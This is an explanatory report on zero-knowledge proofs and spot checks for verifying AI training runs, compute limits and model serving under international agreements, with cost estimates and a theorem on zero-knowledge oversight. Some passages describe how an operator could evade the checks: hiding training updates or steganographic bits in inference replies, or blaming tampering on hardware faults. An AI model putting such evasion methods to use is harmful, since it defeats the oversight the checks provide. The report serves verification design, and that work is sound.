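*Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (Garg, Goel and colleagues, 2023) formally defines a proof of the steps. The developer commits to the data set and the finished model, then proves that a declared procedure turns the data into the model. The checker sees the two commitments and the procedure's settings, such as the number of steps, the batch size and the architecture, and can calculate from these settings how much computation the run took. By the usual rule of thumb, training takes about 6 FLOP per weight for each token, so a model with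 10 billion weights trained on a trillion tokens requires about 6 × 10²² FLOP.

A proof of the score, like a proof of inference, covers only the finished weights, so it can't show where they came from or how much computing was used to train them. A very good score suggests that someone did a lot of training, but how much depends on data and training methods, which differ between developers and keep improving.

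### What one training step requires

In each training step, a forward pass runs the model on a batch of examples, a backward pass computes the gradient of the error with respect to each weight, and an update uses these gradients to change the weights.

Suppose a model has two weights, a = 3 and b = 2, and multiplies its input by a and then by b. The input is 2, the correct output is 10, the loss is half the square of the error, and the learning rate is 0.01.

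| Part | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Forward pass | Middle value: a × input = 3 × 2 | 6 |
| | Output: b × middle value = 2 × 6 | 12 |
| Backward pass | Error: 12 − 10 | 2 |
| | Gradient for b: error × middle value = 2 × 6 | 12 |
| | Gradient for the middle value: error × b = 2 × 2 | 4 |
| | Gradient for a: 4 × input = 4 × 2 | 8 |
| Update | New a: 3 − 0.01 × 8 | 2.92 |
| | New b: 2 − 0.01 × 12 | 1.88 |

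The new weights give an output of about 10.98, which is closer to 10. A proof of this step shows that all eight lines are correct while keeping the numbers secret.

In a real model, a and b are large matrices. Each matrix product in the forward pass requires two more in the backward pass, one to compute the gradient of the weights and one to carry the error back to the previous layer. A training step therefore takes about three times as much arithmetic as running the model on the same text. The prover can handle the matrix products with sum-check and the rounding with lookup tables, as in proofs of inference, but it must cover many more intermediate results. Xia and colleagues report that proving one fine-tuning step of a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total. The work fits on an 80-gigabyte GPU only because the prover handles one layer at a time.

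The nonlinear functions need extra care because they affect both passes. ReLU, a common one, replaces negative numbers with zero in the forward pass, and the gradient must be zero in the same places in the backward pass. *zkDL* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023) has the prover split each number into its absolute value and a sign bit, which is 1 for positive numbers and 0 for negative ones. For −3, the absolute value is 3 and the sign bit is 0. The proof then confirms that 3 × (2×0 − 1) gives back −3, that the output is 3 × 0 = 0, and that the gradient is also multiplied by 0. Using the same bit in both passes keeps the prover from treating a number as positive in one and negative in the other.

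### Folding many steps into one proof

A training run may have hundreds of thousands of steps, and a checker would not want a separate proof for each. To link the steps, each proof includes commitments to the model's state before and after the step. If one valid proof covers the step from state 1 to state 2, another covers the step from state 2 to state 3, and both contain the same commitment to state 2, then the two steps together lead correctly from state 1 to state 3.

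The prover can replace these two proofs with one. Checking a proof is a short computation, so the prover can prove that it checked both proofs and that both passed. The new proof covers the training from state 1 to state 3 and doesn't have to be longer than either of the originals. The prover can repeat this until a single short proof covers the entire run. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a system that first combines the step proofs for each pass through the data, then combines the resulting proofs. Several machines can prove different steps at the same time.

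Kaizen, the system presented in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024), produces a new proof after each training step that covers all the training so far. The developer doesn't have to decide in advance how long to train, and the proof stays the same size however many steps it covers. However, the prover must do the extra work of proving a check at every step.

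### From logistic regression to language models

The first systems handled very small models. Garg and colleagues tested theirs on logistic regression, a simple method that predicts a yes or a no from a weighted sum of a record's features. The data set had 262,144 records with 1,024 features each, about 4 gigabytes. Training took about one second. Proving the training took 518 seconds, plus 3,690 seconds for data checks that the developer could reuse when training another model on the same records. Other researchers had earlier tried a general proof system on a similar model, but it ran out of memory with only 2,000 records.

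Proofs of training for neural networks came soon afterwards. The first version of zkDL, which the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR, 2023) announced in July 2023, took less than a minute to prove each training step for a network with 200 million parameters. By the end of the year, Sun and colleagues reported less than a second per step for a network with 10 million parameters. They gained much of this speed by stacking similar operations from different layers and steps and proving them together on a GPU.

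| System | Model | Time to prove | Proof size | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues, 2023 | Logistic regression, 1,024 features | 70 minutes for the whole run | Under 350 MB | 27 seconds |
| zkDL, July 2023 | 200 million parameters | Under a minute per step | Under 20 kB per step | – |
| zkDL, December 2023 | 10 million parameters | Under a second per step | – | – |
| Kaizen, 2024 | 10 million parameters | 22 minutes per step | 1.36 MB for the whole run | 0.1 seconds |

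Kaizen is much slower than zkDL for a model of the same size, partly because each of its proofs covers the whole run so far. Its test model was also an image classifier that uses each weight many times per image, so a step involves more arithmetic than one would expect from the number of parameters. Later figures for Kaizen are somewhat better, at 882 seconds per step, but proving 10,000 steps would still take about 102 days.

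Researchers have so far proved steps of fine-tuning for large language models. VeriLoRA proves updates to a small add-on for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. According to Xia and colleagues, each step takes 122 to 249 seconds to prove, about 1,000 times as long as running the step. If the same overhead applied to a training run that cost $100 million, proving every step would cost about $100 billion.

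### Proving the score instead

A proof of the score avoids this computation because it leaves out the training. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, October 2026) described a system of this kind.

1. The checker chooses what to measure and which scores are acceptable.
2. The developer commits to the finished weights.
3. The checker chooses test texts and sends them to the developer.
4. The developer runs the model on the texts and proves the score.

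The standard score is the model's loss, which is the sum of the negative natural logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to each token that actually comes next. If the model gave two tokens probabilities of 1/2 and 1/4, the loss is 0.69 + 1.39 = 2.08. The developer has to commit to the weights before seeing the test texts, so it can't train the model on them.

This is essentially a proof of inference with one more calculation at the end, so the work it takes doesn't depend on how long the training took. For a text of 512 tokens, Liang and colleagues report proving times of 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking a proof takes less than half a second. The proofs for the smaller models are 17 to 20 megabytes, and committing to their weights takes another 138 to 206 seconds, once per model. All the times are sums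 of separate benchmarks of the main operations, run on made-up data of the right size, rather than timings of complete proofs for real models.

The checker can use other scores too. An unusually low loss on a document suggests that the developer trained on it, and a difference in loss between texts about two groups of people may reveal unfair treatment. Such proofs could support an agreement that requires models to pass certain tests, as long as proofs of inference show that the model in use matches the same commitment.

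For some simple models, a developer can prove that training gave the right result without proving each step. *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to prove that the finished model is close to the mathematically best one, however it was trained. This avoids a weakness in proofs of the steps, which is that a developer who chooses the random seed can bias the model while carrying out every step correctly. The method works for logistic regression and other convex problems, where the loss has no misleading low points, but not for neural networks. It also can't show whether a developer kept to a limit on computing power, since the same model could be reached with more computing or less.

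### A design for frontier training

*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) proposes a way to prove claims about the training steps with much less computation. The GPUs train the model almost as usual while the developer commits to intermediate results. Afterwards, the developer proves only the parts that the checker picks at random. The design combines the spot checks used in recomputation with zero-knowledge proofs, so the checker never sees the weights or the data.

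The example figures are for a model like Meta's Llama 3.1 405B (405 billion parameters in 126 layers) with an assumed training budget of $100 million.

Before training, the developer writes a specification of one complete training step, including every operation in every layer, the number formats, the order of additions and the rule for choosing batches. It publishes a single hash that commits it to the specification, the data set and the starting weights. The specification stays secret, so the checker learns little about the architecture beyond the number of layers and the approximate size. The checker also commits to a secret random seed before training starts.

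The checker next picks random examples from the committed data set. The developer runs one full training step on them and proves that the step followed the specification. Without this first proof, the specification would only describe what the developer intended to run.

During training, the GPUs hash each of six sets of intermediate results in every layer into a Merkle root. Each step produces 756 roots, covering about 35 gigabytes of data. The developer publishes the roots in a chain in which each entry depends on the one before.

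A developer could invent a consistent set of hashes for a training run that never took place. To prevent this, a device on the cables between servers also hashes the traffic. The servers in a large training run have to exchange results at every step, so the checker can demand proof that the numbers in the developer's commitments are the ones that crossed the cables.

**Random challenges.** At the end of the run, the checker signs the last entry in the chain, which fixes the whole record, and only then reveals the random seed. The seed determines which steps, layers and individual numbers the developer must account for. The developer loads the weights for each chosen step and reruns that step to recover the intermediate results, which works only because training was exactly repeatable.

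One copy of the weights takes up about 810 gigabytes, so copies from each of the last 100 steps take up about 81 terabytes. To answer challenges about the entire run, the developer must either keep every copy or recreate the missing ones from earlier snapshots. If the developer can't produce a chosen value, the checker rejects the run instead of picking another value. Otherwise, a developer could claim to have lost the evidence for any incriminating step.

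For each challenge, the developer runs a public checking program on the recovered numbers and proves that the program accepted them. It does this with a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which can prove that any ordinary program ran correctly. The numbers and the specification are secret inputs, and the checker receives a proof of about 200 kilobytes.

### Proving the GPU's own arithmetic

The proof has to reproduce the exact numbers that the GPUs computed, including their rounding errors, because the hashes and the network traffic contain those numbers. Proofs of inference usually cover a version of the model rounded to integers, which would not work here.

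GPUs usually train models in bfloat16, a format in which each number has a sign, an exponent and about two or three significant digits. They add up the products in a more precise 32-bit format. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues treat the sign, exponent and digits as separate whole numbers and write equations for the rules the chip follows when it multiplies, adds and rounds. The equations must hold for the chip's rounded answer even when exact arithmetic would give a different one. Each multiplication and addition takes about 90 equations.

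This precision rules out Freivalds' test, the quickest way to check a matrix product. The test adds the numbers in a different order from the GPU, so its rounding errors differ and it would reject honest results. Instead, the checker picks 4,605 random entries from each product, and the developer proves each one is correct. If 1% of the entries are wrong, the chance of missing them all is about 10⁻²⁰. But a single wrong entry in a product with 2,048 rows and 16,384 columns would go undetected more than 99.9% of the time. It remains an open question how small a change could still help a developer cheat.

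Sampling cuts the number of equations for a full training step from 5.5 × 10¹⁸ to 2.6 × 10¹³. On 1,024 GPUs, the proof would take about seven hours instead of roughly 170 years. Both estimates assume that each GPU can prove a million equations per second, which Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say may be optimistic.

### A compute limit as a running condition

The same design can enforce a limit while the run is still in progress. Before training, the developer commits to a maximum number of FLOPs. Each step proof then includes a public counter that follows the rule

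total after this step = total after the previous step + FLOPs in this step.

The program calculates the FLOPs in each step from the secret specification. The proof is valid only if the total does not exceed the maximum.

Suppose the maximum is 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold above which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. If each step takes 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, the developer can train for 250,000 steps. One more step would bring the counter to 1.000004 × 10²⁵, so the developer could not produce a valid proof for that step.

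The counter adds up the computing that developers declare, so a developer who wanted to exceed the limit would try to do more computing than the specification describes. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider four ways to do this.

| Hidden work | How the checker finds it |
|---|---|
| Wider layers | The committed weights don't have the declared shape, which opening a single weight can show |
| More layers | The gradients don't match the declared depth, and the servers exchange more data |
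| More training data | Some batches contain examples from outside the committed data set |
| More steps | The network device records more exchanges than the declared steps would produce |

A small number of random checks can detect undeclared training data. If a developer trains on twice as much data as it declared, about half of the training steps use undeclared examples, and seven checks would have a 99.2% chance of finding at least one such step. If it trains on 10% more data than it declared, 49 checks are needed for a 99% chance. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the proofs needed to enforce a compute limit would cost only $15,000 to $25,000, because exceeding the limit by much leaves many traces.

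These checks all rely on the extra work happening within the declared run. A developer could train a model elsewhere, commit to the result as its "starting weights" and begin counting from zero, and every later proof would still be valid. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues defer proving the origin of the starting weights to a later version. For models trained from scratch, one remedy would be to generate the starting weights from an agreed random seed, much as Choi and colleagues do in their proof of training data.

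### What it might cost

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect the design to add about 2% to 10% to the cost of training. They think a deployable proof of concept could be ready in about 36 months, compared with six to ten years for special verification chips. These are estimates, since nobody has built the complete system.

| Source of extra cost | Share of training cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly repeatable training | 1.6–8.2% | Measured on a 7-billion-parameter model with eight GPUs |
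| Hashing intermediate results | 0.5–1.5% | Estimated for improved code; a test version took 1.6–3.3% |
| Storing weights | Under 0.1% | Estimated |
| Proofs for challenges | About 0.3% | Estimated |

Only the largest item has been measured directly, and that measurement may not apply to frontier training. The overhead rose from 1.6% for texts of 2,048 tokens to 8.2% for texts of 8,192, so it would probably be higher for longer texts. Exact repeatability added more overhead than this in the *ReplayAudit* tests on a model of the same size, though with different settings. The eight-GPU test also used only one way of dividing the work. Large runs often split single matrix products among the GPUs in a server as well, and existing methods of making this repeatable reduce the speed of the exchanges by 64% to 89%. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose writing special code to avoid this slowdown.

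The 0.3% for proofs pays for about 10,000 small checks, 600 larger ones and ten complete steps. A stricter inspection could fully check 1,000 random steps, but at about $14,000 per step it would cost $14 million, or 14% of the training budget. If 1% of the steps were false, it would miss them all only about once in 23,000 attempts. A single false step in a run of 100,000 would still go undetected 99% of the time.

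This seems good enough for a compute limit, which a developer can't exceed by much without many false steps, but not for a rule that a single bad step could break.

### What the design doesn't cover

The riskiest missing piece is a zero-knowledge proof of a complete backward pass through a language model in the GPU's own number format, which nobody has yet produced. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues are first targeting a model with only a million parameters, and say a fundamental obstacle to this proof would force them to redesign the protocol.

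The design also covers only dense models, in which every token passes through all the weights. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token goes to only some of the sub-networks, and the model's own computations during training determine which ones. The developer would also have to commit to these routing choices and prove that it followed them. As with FlashProve, the proof could take less computation than one for a dense model of the same total size.

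Reinforcement learning is harder to include, because the developer can't commit in advance to examples that the model has yet to write. One solution is to commit to the random seeds the model uses to write them, so the developer can later prove that the examples came from the declared model. The developer must also prove how it scored the examples. This is simplest when a fixed rule gives the score, such as whether a program passes its tests. If another AI model gives the score, that model needs its own training record. Since many frontier models now combine mixture-of-experts designs with extensive reinforcement learning, the present version could cover only part of their training.

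A device on the cables between servers also can't observe the data that GPUs exchange within a server. For that part of the work, the checker has only the developer's commitments. Training across several data centres raises a similar problem, because different organisations may control different parts of the network.

Finally, GPUs occasionally flip a bit without reporting a fault, so even honest training runs contain errors. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect 100 to 1,000 in a run of this size. A single error looks the same as deliberate tampering, so a cheat could try to pass off tampering as hardware errors. The checker would need a statistical test to tell the two apart, and none exists yet. Both sides would also have to agree before the run on how many unexplained mismatches to allow.

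## How much of a data centre's work must be proved

Most writers on AI treaties dismiss zero-knowledge proofs as too expensive. Shavit set them aside for this reason in 2023 and based his plan on recomputation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al.) puts the overhead for training at about 500,000 times. At that rate, proving every step of a $100 million training run would cost about $50 trillion.

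The other main reports rely on hardware and access instead. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues propose installing single-purpose verification devices in data centres and building a separate data centre, checked by both sides, where each could test the other's evidence in private. They think a few years of serious effort could make rules on data-centre computing verifiable.

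*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, describes a way to account for how AI chips are used. Inspectors count the chips, each data centre logs what its chips did, and a checker reruns part of the logged work in a data centre that both sides trust. The owner must then show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run. Scher and Thiergart also suggest slowing the connections between groups of, for example, 128 chips, so that each group can still answer prompts but can't easily train with the others. They call a data centre trusted by both sides "a tall order" and note that physical inspections can often substitute for missing technology.

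With spot checks, the inspected side would prove only a small sample of its work. The objection to proofs is based on the assumption that it would have to prove most or all of it.

### The arithmetic of spot checks

Suppose a data centre answers prompts and commits to every request and reply. If its owner sets aside a share f of its computing power for proofs, and the overhead is c, it can prove a fraction

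s = f / c

of its work. If the checker draws each item independently with probability s, the chance that m false items all escape is

(1 − s)ᵐ.

For small s, the chance of catching at least one reaches 95% when m is about 3/s.

Let f be 0.1%, or one GPU in every thousand. With an overhead of 1,000,000, the owner can prove one item in a billion, and about three billion false items get through before the chance of detection reaches 95%. With an overhead of 72, FlashProve's average, the owner can prove one item in 72,000, and the number of false items that get through falls to about 216,000. At an overhead of 95, the top of the range Pogorelec gives for FlashProve, it would be about 285,000.

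The number of false items matters here, however much honest work surrounds them. A provider that falsified one reply in a hundred would reach 216,000 false replies after sending 21.6 million, which a busy service could do quickly.

Spot checks of this kind help less with training, which consists of fewer and much larger items. If proving a step takes 500,000 times as much computation as running it, proving one step of a 100,000-step run takes five times as much computation as the whole run. The training design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues avoids this by sampling within each step. Their figure of $14,000 per step is about 14 times the cost of the step itself in a $100 million run of that length, so 0.1% of the budget would pay for proofs of seven steps.

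### The exchange on LessWrong

In August 2026, a post on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, used this argument to question the standard verdict. It responded to Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project for an agreement that would monitor most of the world's AI chips. The project's optimistic estimate is that 0.1% of the world's computing power might escape monitoring. The post's target was therefore to slow secret training on the monitored chips a thousandfold, because beyond that point the unmonitored chips would matter more.

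An operator could claim that its racks of chips are answering prompts while secretly using them to train a model together. The racks would have to exchange updates to the weights, which the operator could disguise as replies. In one analysis, which included tests on tiny models, proving a token took over a million times as long as computing it. But with 0.1% of the computing power set aside for proofs, the racks could send only about a billion false tokens before the operator should expect to get caught. That is a few gigabytes, while one uncompressed update to a model with a trillion weights takes up about a terabyte. The author noted that people with far more expertise had reached the opposite conclusion, and asked for corrections.

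A Plan A co-author replied that he had overlooked that the sample could be chosen afterwards, and had imagined a proof for every token. He then passed on an objection from zero-knowledge proof specialists. A model chooses each token using results it has computed for all the text so far. If the proof has to cover those results too, a context of 10,000 tokens makes it take about 10,000 times as much computation.

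The post's author answered that the proof needn't start from the beginning of the text. As a model writes, it saves numbers called keys and values for every token so that it doesn't have to compute them again. The provider could publish hashes of these numbers, and the proof would then cover only the step from the saved numbers to the next token and its keys and values.

But this answer exposed an error in the original estimate. A false step can now hide data in the new keys and values as well as in the token. The author estimated that the keys and values take up around 30 kilobytes per token for Kimi K3, a large Chinese model, so a billion false steps could carry tens of terabytes instead of a few gigabytes. The author still thought this wasn't too bad.

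That seems right for training a frontier model from scratch, but the margin is smaller than it looks because updates can be compressed. Covenant-72B, a model trained over slow connections, used updates 146 times smaller than full-precision ones. At that ratio, an update for a trillion-weight model would be about 27 gigabytes, and three billion false steps, the number at which the chance of detection reaches 95%, could carry about 3,300 updates. If 20 copies of the model each sent an update every 30 steps, as in the Covenant run, these would last about 5,000 steps, which could be enough to fine-tune an existing model.

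### Proving a whole reply at once

Newer systems that prove an entire sequence at once largely answer the specialists' objection, because their overhead already includes proving the context. The next table compares the options, with 0.1% of computing power set aside for proofs and 18 bits allowed for each false token, enough to pick one token from a vocabulary of 262,144.

| What each proof covers | Overhead | Share proved | False items before 95% detection | Data they could carry |
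|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token, without the cost of its context | 1,000,000 | 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 7 GB |
| One token and 10,000 tokens of context | 10 billion | 1 in 10 trillion | 30 trillion | 67 TB |
| One token, starting from hashed keys and values | 1,000,000 | 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 90 TB |
| A whole request of 1,024 tokens | 72 | 1 in 72,000 | 216,000 | 0.5 GB |

The first row is the post's original estimate. The next two rows correct it in different ways and give about the same result. Proving whole requests lets through over a hundred thousand times less data than either correction, even though each false item can be a whole request instead of one token.

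Solberg (2026) shows in *Sable* that this works for longer texts. His system proves replies from models with about 32 billion parameters and handles up to 16,384 tokens at once, 16 times FlashProve's limit. A proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens with his own serving software. Longer contexts take more time to prove. One sequence of 16,384 tokens took 398 seconds, while four sequences of 4,096 tokens took 253 seconds in total. This increase is far smaller than the ten-thousandfold increase in the objection. Nobody has yet reported such figures for contexts of hundreds of thousands of tokens.

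Sable isn't zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would be enough to reveal a secret model's weights. Proving one in every 50,000 requests would produce that many proofs after a billion requests. He therefore offers Sable for models whose weights are already public. The proofs would be cheap, at 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens, or about $1,300 for all 20,000. FlashProve hides the weights, and its commitment covers about 16 million proved requests. If one in every 72,000 requests were proved, the commitment would last for more than a trillion requests.

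The figure of 0.5 GB also assumes that the proof checks every token. According to Solberg, FlashProve checks only one token per request by default. Checking one token might expose a provider that used another model for the whole reply, but would usually miss one that altered a few tokens to hide a message. FlashProve can also check every token of a finished reply, but this test is looser than requiring each token to be the one the model ranked highest. Sable checks every token, where the reply stops, and any random choices the model made.

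Spot checks can't catch data hidden in mismatches that the rules allow. If a company serves its floating-point model but proves the integer version, the checker has to accept some mismatches. According to the LessWrong post, a provider could use this freedom to hide about 0.3 bits in each token, or about 37 gigabytes over a trillion tokens. Proving a larger sample wouldn't reduce that amount, because every reply containing hidden data would pass. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* sets a target of less than 0.01% for the capacity of hidden channels, whereas 0.3 bits is perhaps a tenth of the information in a typical token.

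Serving the integer model itself closes this gap, but the integer model can be slightly worse than the original. For one of the models Solberg tested, the integer version chose the same next token as the original 86% of the time. It scored 81.8% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, compared with 83.2% for the original.

### Recomputing replies instead

A checker can also test a sample of replies by rerunning the model. What this test reveals and what it establishes depend on who trusts the server used.

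If the checker trusts the server, it can know exactly which program and weights the server runs. No procedure can tell for every possible program whether it is secretly training a model, but the parties can avoid this problem by approving a list of models and inference programs in advance. The server then confirms that an approved model and program produced the reply.

The prover risks leaks because its weights, code and customers' prompts end up on a machine that its rival controls. The LessWrong post cites an estimate that physical isolation could limit leaks from such a server to kilobits per second. At one kilobit per second, a trillion-weight model stored at one byte per weight would take about 250 years to leak, but a megabyte of code describing a valuable training method would take just over two hours.

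If only the prover trusts the server, the secrets stay on the prover's side. The server receives the recorded input for a sampled item and must reproduce the recorded output, while the checker sees only commitments to the input and output. A device that both sides trust probably has to compute the hashes. The checker can't read the program, so it can't tell which model ran. It can only limit the size of each input and output and the amount of computation allowed between them.

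Daniel Reuter and colleagues proposed in 2026 that limits of this kind could rule out training while allowing inference. A co-author explained in the LessWrong discussion that, once the model and code are fixed, even a million-token prompt is only about 2 megabytes of input. To repeat one training step, the server would also need the current state of the training, which is 10 to 20 terabytes for a model like Kimi K3. A developer would therefore need to compress the state by a factor of millions to get a training step past the limit. The approach looks promising, but the post's author hadn't yet worked out whether it succeeds.

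| | Server the checker trusts | Server the prover trusts | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrets at risk | Weights, code and prompts | Few, since they stay with the prover | None beyond the statement proved |
| Computing per checked item | About 10 times the original | About the same as the original | About 72 times the original |
| False items before 95% detection | 30,000 | 3,000 | 216,000 |
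| What a pass establishes | An approved program gave this output | This output follows from a small input and limited computing | The committed model gave this output |

The third row again assumes that 0.1% of computing power goes to checking. The factor of 10 is an assumption from the LessWrong post, for a server running software written for the prover's chips, which differ from its own. If that factor is about right, proofs now take only around seven times as much computing power as recomputation on the checker's server, and they let the prover keep its secrets.

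All three methods work best when the original computation can be repeated exactly. That is difficult for mixture-of-experts models, where small numerical differences can send a token to a different sub-network. Roy Rinberg presented a prototype for recomputing replies despite such differences, according to *AViD Workshop 2026*.

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) proposes combining the two kinds of server. Each side supplies machines that it trusts, both sets recompute the sampled work, and the sides compare the results. Neither side has to trust the other's chips, but the machines have to sit in an isolated, guarded room, and only an agreed result can leave it. The paper's second draft made this the first choice and kept zero-knowledge proofs as an option for when they mature. Cankaya has since called that draft outdated, because proofs should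 be viable sooner than it assumed, and expects them to help remove the need for the room.

### What makes a sample trustworthy

The provider has to commit to every request and reply before any are drawn for checking, including the random values the model used to choose its words. Otherwise it could rerun the few selected requests on the approved model and present the new replies as the originals. As in the design for proving training, a missing item should count as a failure. The commitments do not reveal undeclared work, which the checker has to find by other means.

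The provider must not be able to predict which replies will be drawn, and each should be drawn independently. If the checker took every 72,000th reply from a random starting point, each reply would have the right chance of selection, but a provider could space all its false replies 72,000 apart and escape almost every time. Instead, each side can commit to a random number before the replies exist. After the provider has committed to the replies, both sides reveal their numbers, and the checker uses a hash of both numbers and each reply's position to determine whether to select that reply. Neither side can steer the result as long as refusing to reveal a number counts as a violation.

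Even a low chance of detection can deter a state that needs to cheat in secret. Cankaya borrows a model from cryptography in which cheating isn't worthwhile if the chance of getting caught times the resulting loss exceeds the expected gain. A state that would lose a hundred times what it hoped to gain should stop once its chance of detection passes 1%. If one reply in 72,000 is checked, the chance reaches 1% after about 720 false replies.

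This deterrent is weaker if the state can blame a failed check on a faulty chip. Cankaya wants the parties to test the system for false alarms and agree in advance on an investigation that attributes each failure to error or cheating. The parties could also excuse a first failure. It would then take about 342,000 false replies to give a 95% chance of a second failure, compared with 216,000 for a first. That increase seems acceptable if it avoids accusing a rival over a random fault.

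Finally, the agreement has to limit the harm that one unproved item can do. If an item could have any length or use any amount of computing, a provider could hide a lot of training in one item. The parties can cap the size of each item and give longer ones a higher chance of selection. These measures work against secret training, which needs a very large number of false items. They don't work if a single reply from an unapproved model could cause serious harm, for example by helping someone make a weapon, because the check would miss that reply 71,999 times out of 72,000. A rule against even one such reply would require proof of every reply, at about 70 times the cost of serving them.

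## Why facts about the physical world need a trusted measurement

Suppose an agreement caps every training run at 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer trains a model with 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP and proves every step, and the checker rightly accepts the proof. Meanwhile, the developer is training a second model well past the limit on 10,000 chips in an undeclared warehouse. The proof covers only the first run, so the checker cannot use it to detect the second.

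The proof also doesn't show where or when the declared training took place. The developer could have done it on rented chips abroad and used its inspected data centre for something else, and the proof would still be valid. A claim that nothing else ran is even broader, because it covers every chip the developer might have used. Someone has to observe the chips and report what they find, and the proof then relies on that report being accurate.

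A developer might want to keep the report secret too, by letting meters or inspectors examine its work and then proving in zero knowledge that their answers were acceptable. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, October 2026) proves that no method can do this for every kind of claim, unless the checker can recognise a genuine answer without asking for it.

### The hidden row of zeros

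The theorem concerns programs that need answers from an outside source, which cryptographers call an oracle. The program sends the oracle a query and gets an answer, but no information about how the oracle produced it. In one example, the oracle is a laboratory that tests drug candidates. A designer claims to have a molecule that passes certain tests, and wants to prove this to a prospective partner without revealing the molecule's structure. The molecule is the program's secret input. The program submits it to the laboratory and accepts if the results match the claim.

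Chiesa and colleagues show that some programs of this kind have no such proof, even if the checker is allowed to run much longer than the program. Their example is a table of random bits with m columns and 2ᵐ rows, with each row labeled by a different string of m bits. Each entry is set once by a coin toss, and anyone can look it up by giving its row label and column number. The prover claims that some row is all zeros, and the secret is that row's label.

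With m = 100, the table has about 10³⁰ rows. Someone who knows the label needs only 100 look-ups to confirm the claim, but anyone else has to search, and would have about one chance in 10²¹ of finding the label after trying a billion rows.

Suppose a protocol could convince the checker of true claims, expose false ones and keep the label hidden. About 37% of random tables have no all-zero row, so the claim is false for them. A cheat facing such a table can pick a row at random and pretend its entries are zeros. Here is a small case with m = 3, in which the cheat has picked row 101.

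| Row label | Real table | The cheat's altered table |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | 1 0 1 | 1 0 1 |
| 001 | 0 1 1 | 0 1 1 |
| 010 | 1 1 0 | 1 1 0 |
| 011 | 0 0 1 | 0 0 1 |
| 100 | 1 1 1 | 1 1 1 |
| 101 | 0 1 0 | **0 0 0** |
| 110 | 1 0 0 | 1 0 0 |
| 111 | 0 1 1 | 0 1 1 |

The cheating prover runs the honest prover's program with 101 as the secret and answers the program's look-ups from the altered table. The program cannot detect the change, so it sends exactly the messages it would send if the altered table were real.

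The checker makes its own look-ups in the real table, where the claim is false, so it has to reject. If the altered table were the real one, the claim would be true and the checker should accept after seeing the same messages. The two tables differ only in row 101, so the checker can tell the cases apart only by looking at that row, which requires giving the row's label, the secret. So a checker that reliably catches the cheat must also learn from the conversation which row to look at when the prover is honest.

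Formally, the theorem shows that for long enough secrets, three probabilities always add up to more than 0.36: the chance that an honest prover fails, the chance that a cheat passes, and the chance that somebody can work out a valid secret from what the checker saw. A protocol that almost never makes either of the first two errors must therefore reveal the whole secret for more than a third of random tables. This is much worse than falling short of zero knowledge, which forbids even partial leaks.

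More computing power doesn't help the checker find the secret, because the argument doesn't depend on the checker having limited time. The only exception is a checker powerful enough to read all 10³⁰ rows, which could find the secret unaided.

A second prover doesn't help either. Debate is a proposed way to supervise AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. One system makes a claim, another attacks it, and a weaker judge decides. If at least one debater is honest, the judge can check some claims with far less work than a single prover would require. But if both debaters know the secret, the dishonest one can reveal it to the judge. If only the debater making the claim knows it, the opponent and the judge together amount to a single checker, and the theorem still applies.

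The result holds in the random oracle model, where the outside source is a table of independent coin tosses. Real laboratories and meters give more regular results. For example, similar molecules often behave alike, and a protocol for one kind of measurement might exploit that pattern. The theorem also assumes that whoever queries the source knows the query, but a warhead inspector can expose a sealed container to neutrons without knowing what is inside. So the theorem rules out a universal method, and designers have to find a separate solution for each kind of measurement.

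### Signed answers

The checker in the proof has to ask the question itself because it can't otherwise tell whether an answer is genuine. Chiesa and colleagues remove the difficulty by having the source sign its answers. A signer has a secret signing key and publishes a matching verification key. Anyone can use the verification key to check a signature, but only the holder of the signing key can sign a new message. For a query q, the source then returns

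(a, σ), where σ = Sign(signing key, (q, a)),

instead of the answer a alone.

As the prover runs the program, it records each query and its signed answer. Handing over this record would convince the checker, but the queries in it may contain the secret. So the prover keeps the record and proves in zero knowledge that it has a secret and a record for which the program accepts and every signature is valid. An ordinary zero-knowledge proof is enough, because checking a record doesn't require querying the source. To prove a false claim, the prover would need a valid signature on an answer that the source never gave. The construction assumes only a secure hash function, and its proofs are quick to check.

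If a power meter signs a reading every minute, a data centre's operator could prove that the year's 525,600 readings add up to less than an agreed amount of energy without revealing any of them. Each signed message has to include the meter's number and the minute, or the operator could use a low reading twice. The program that checks the readings also has to require one for every minute, or the operator could leave out the high ones.

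The scheme moves the trust to the signer. The signer sees every query, so the prover has to trust it with their contents. The checker has to trust it to sign only genuine answers and to guard its key, since anyone who stole the key could prove anything. Chiesa and colleagues suggest that the laboratory, a physician or a piece of trusted hardware could do the signing. A company and its business partner can probably agree on a laboratory, but two rival states have no such signer and would have to build one.

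### Chips that sign for themselves

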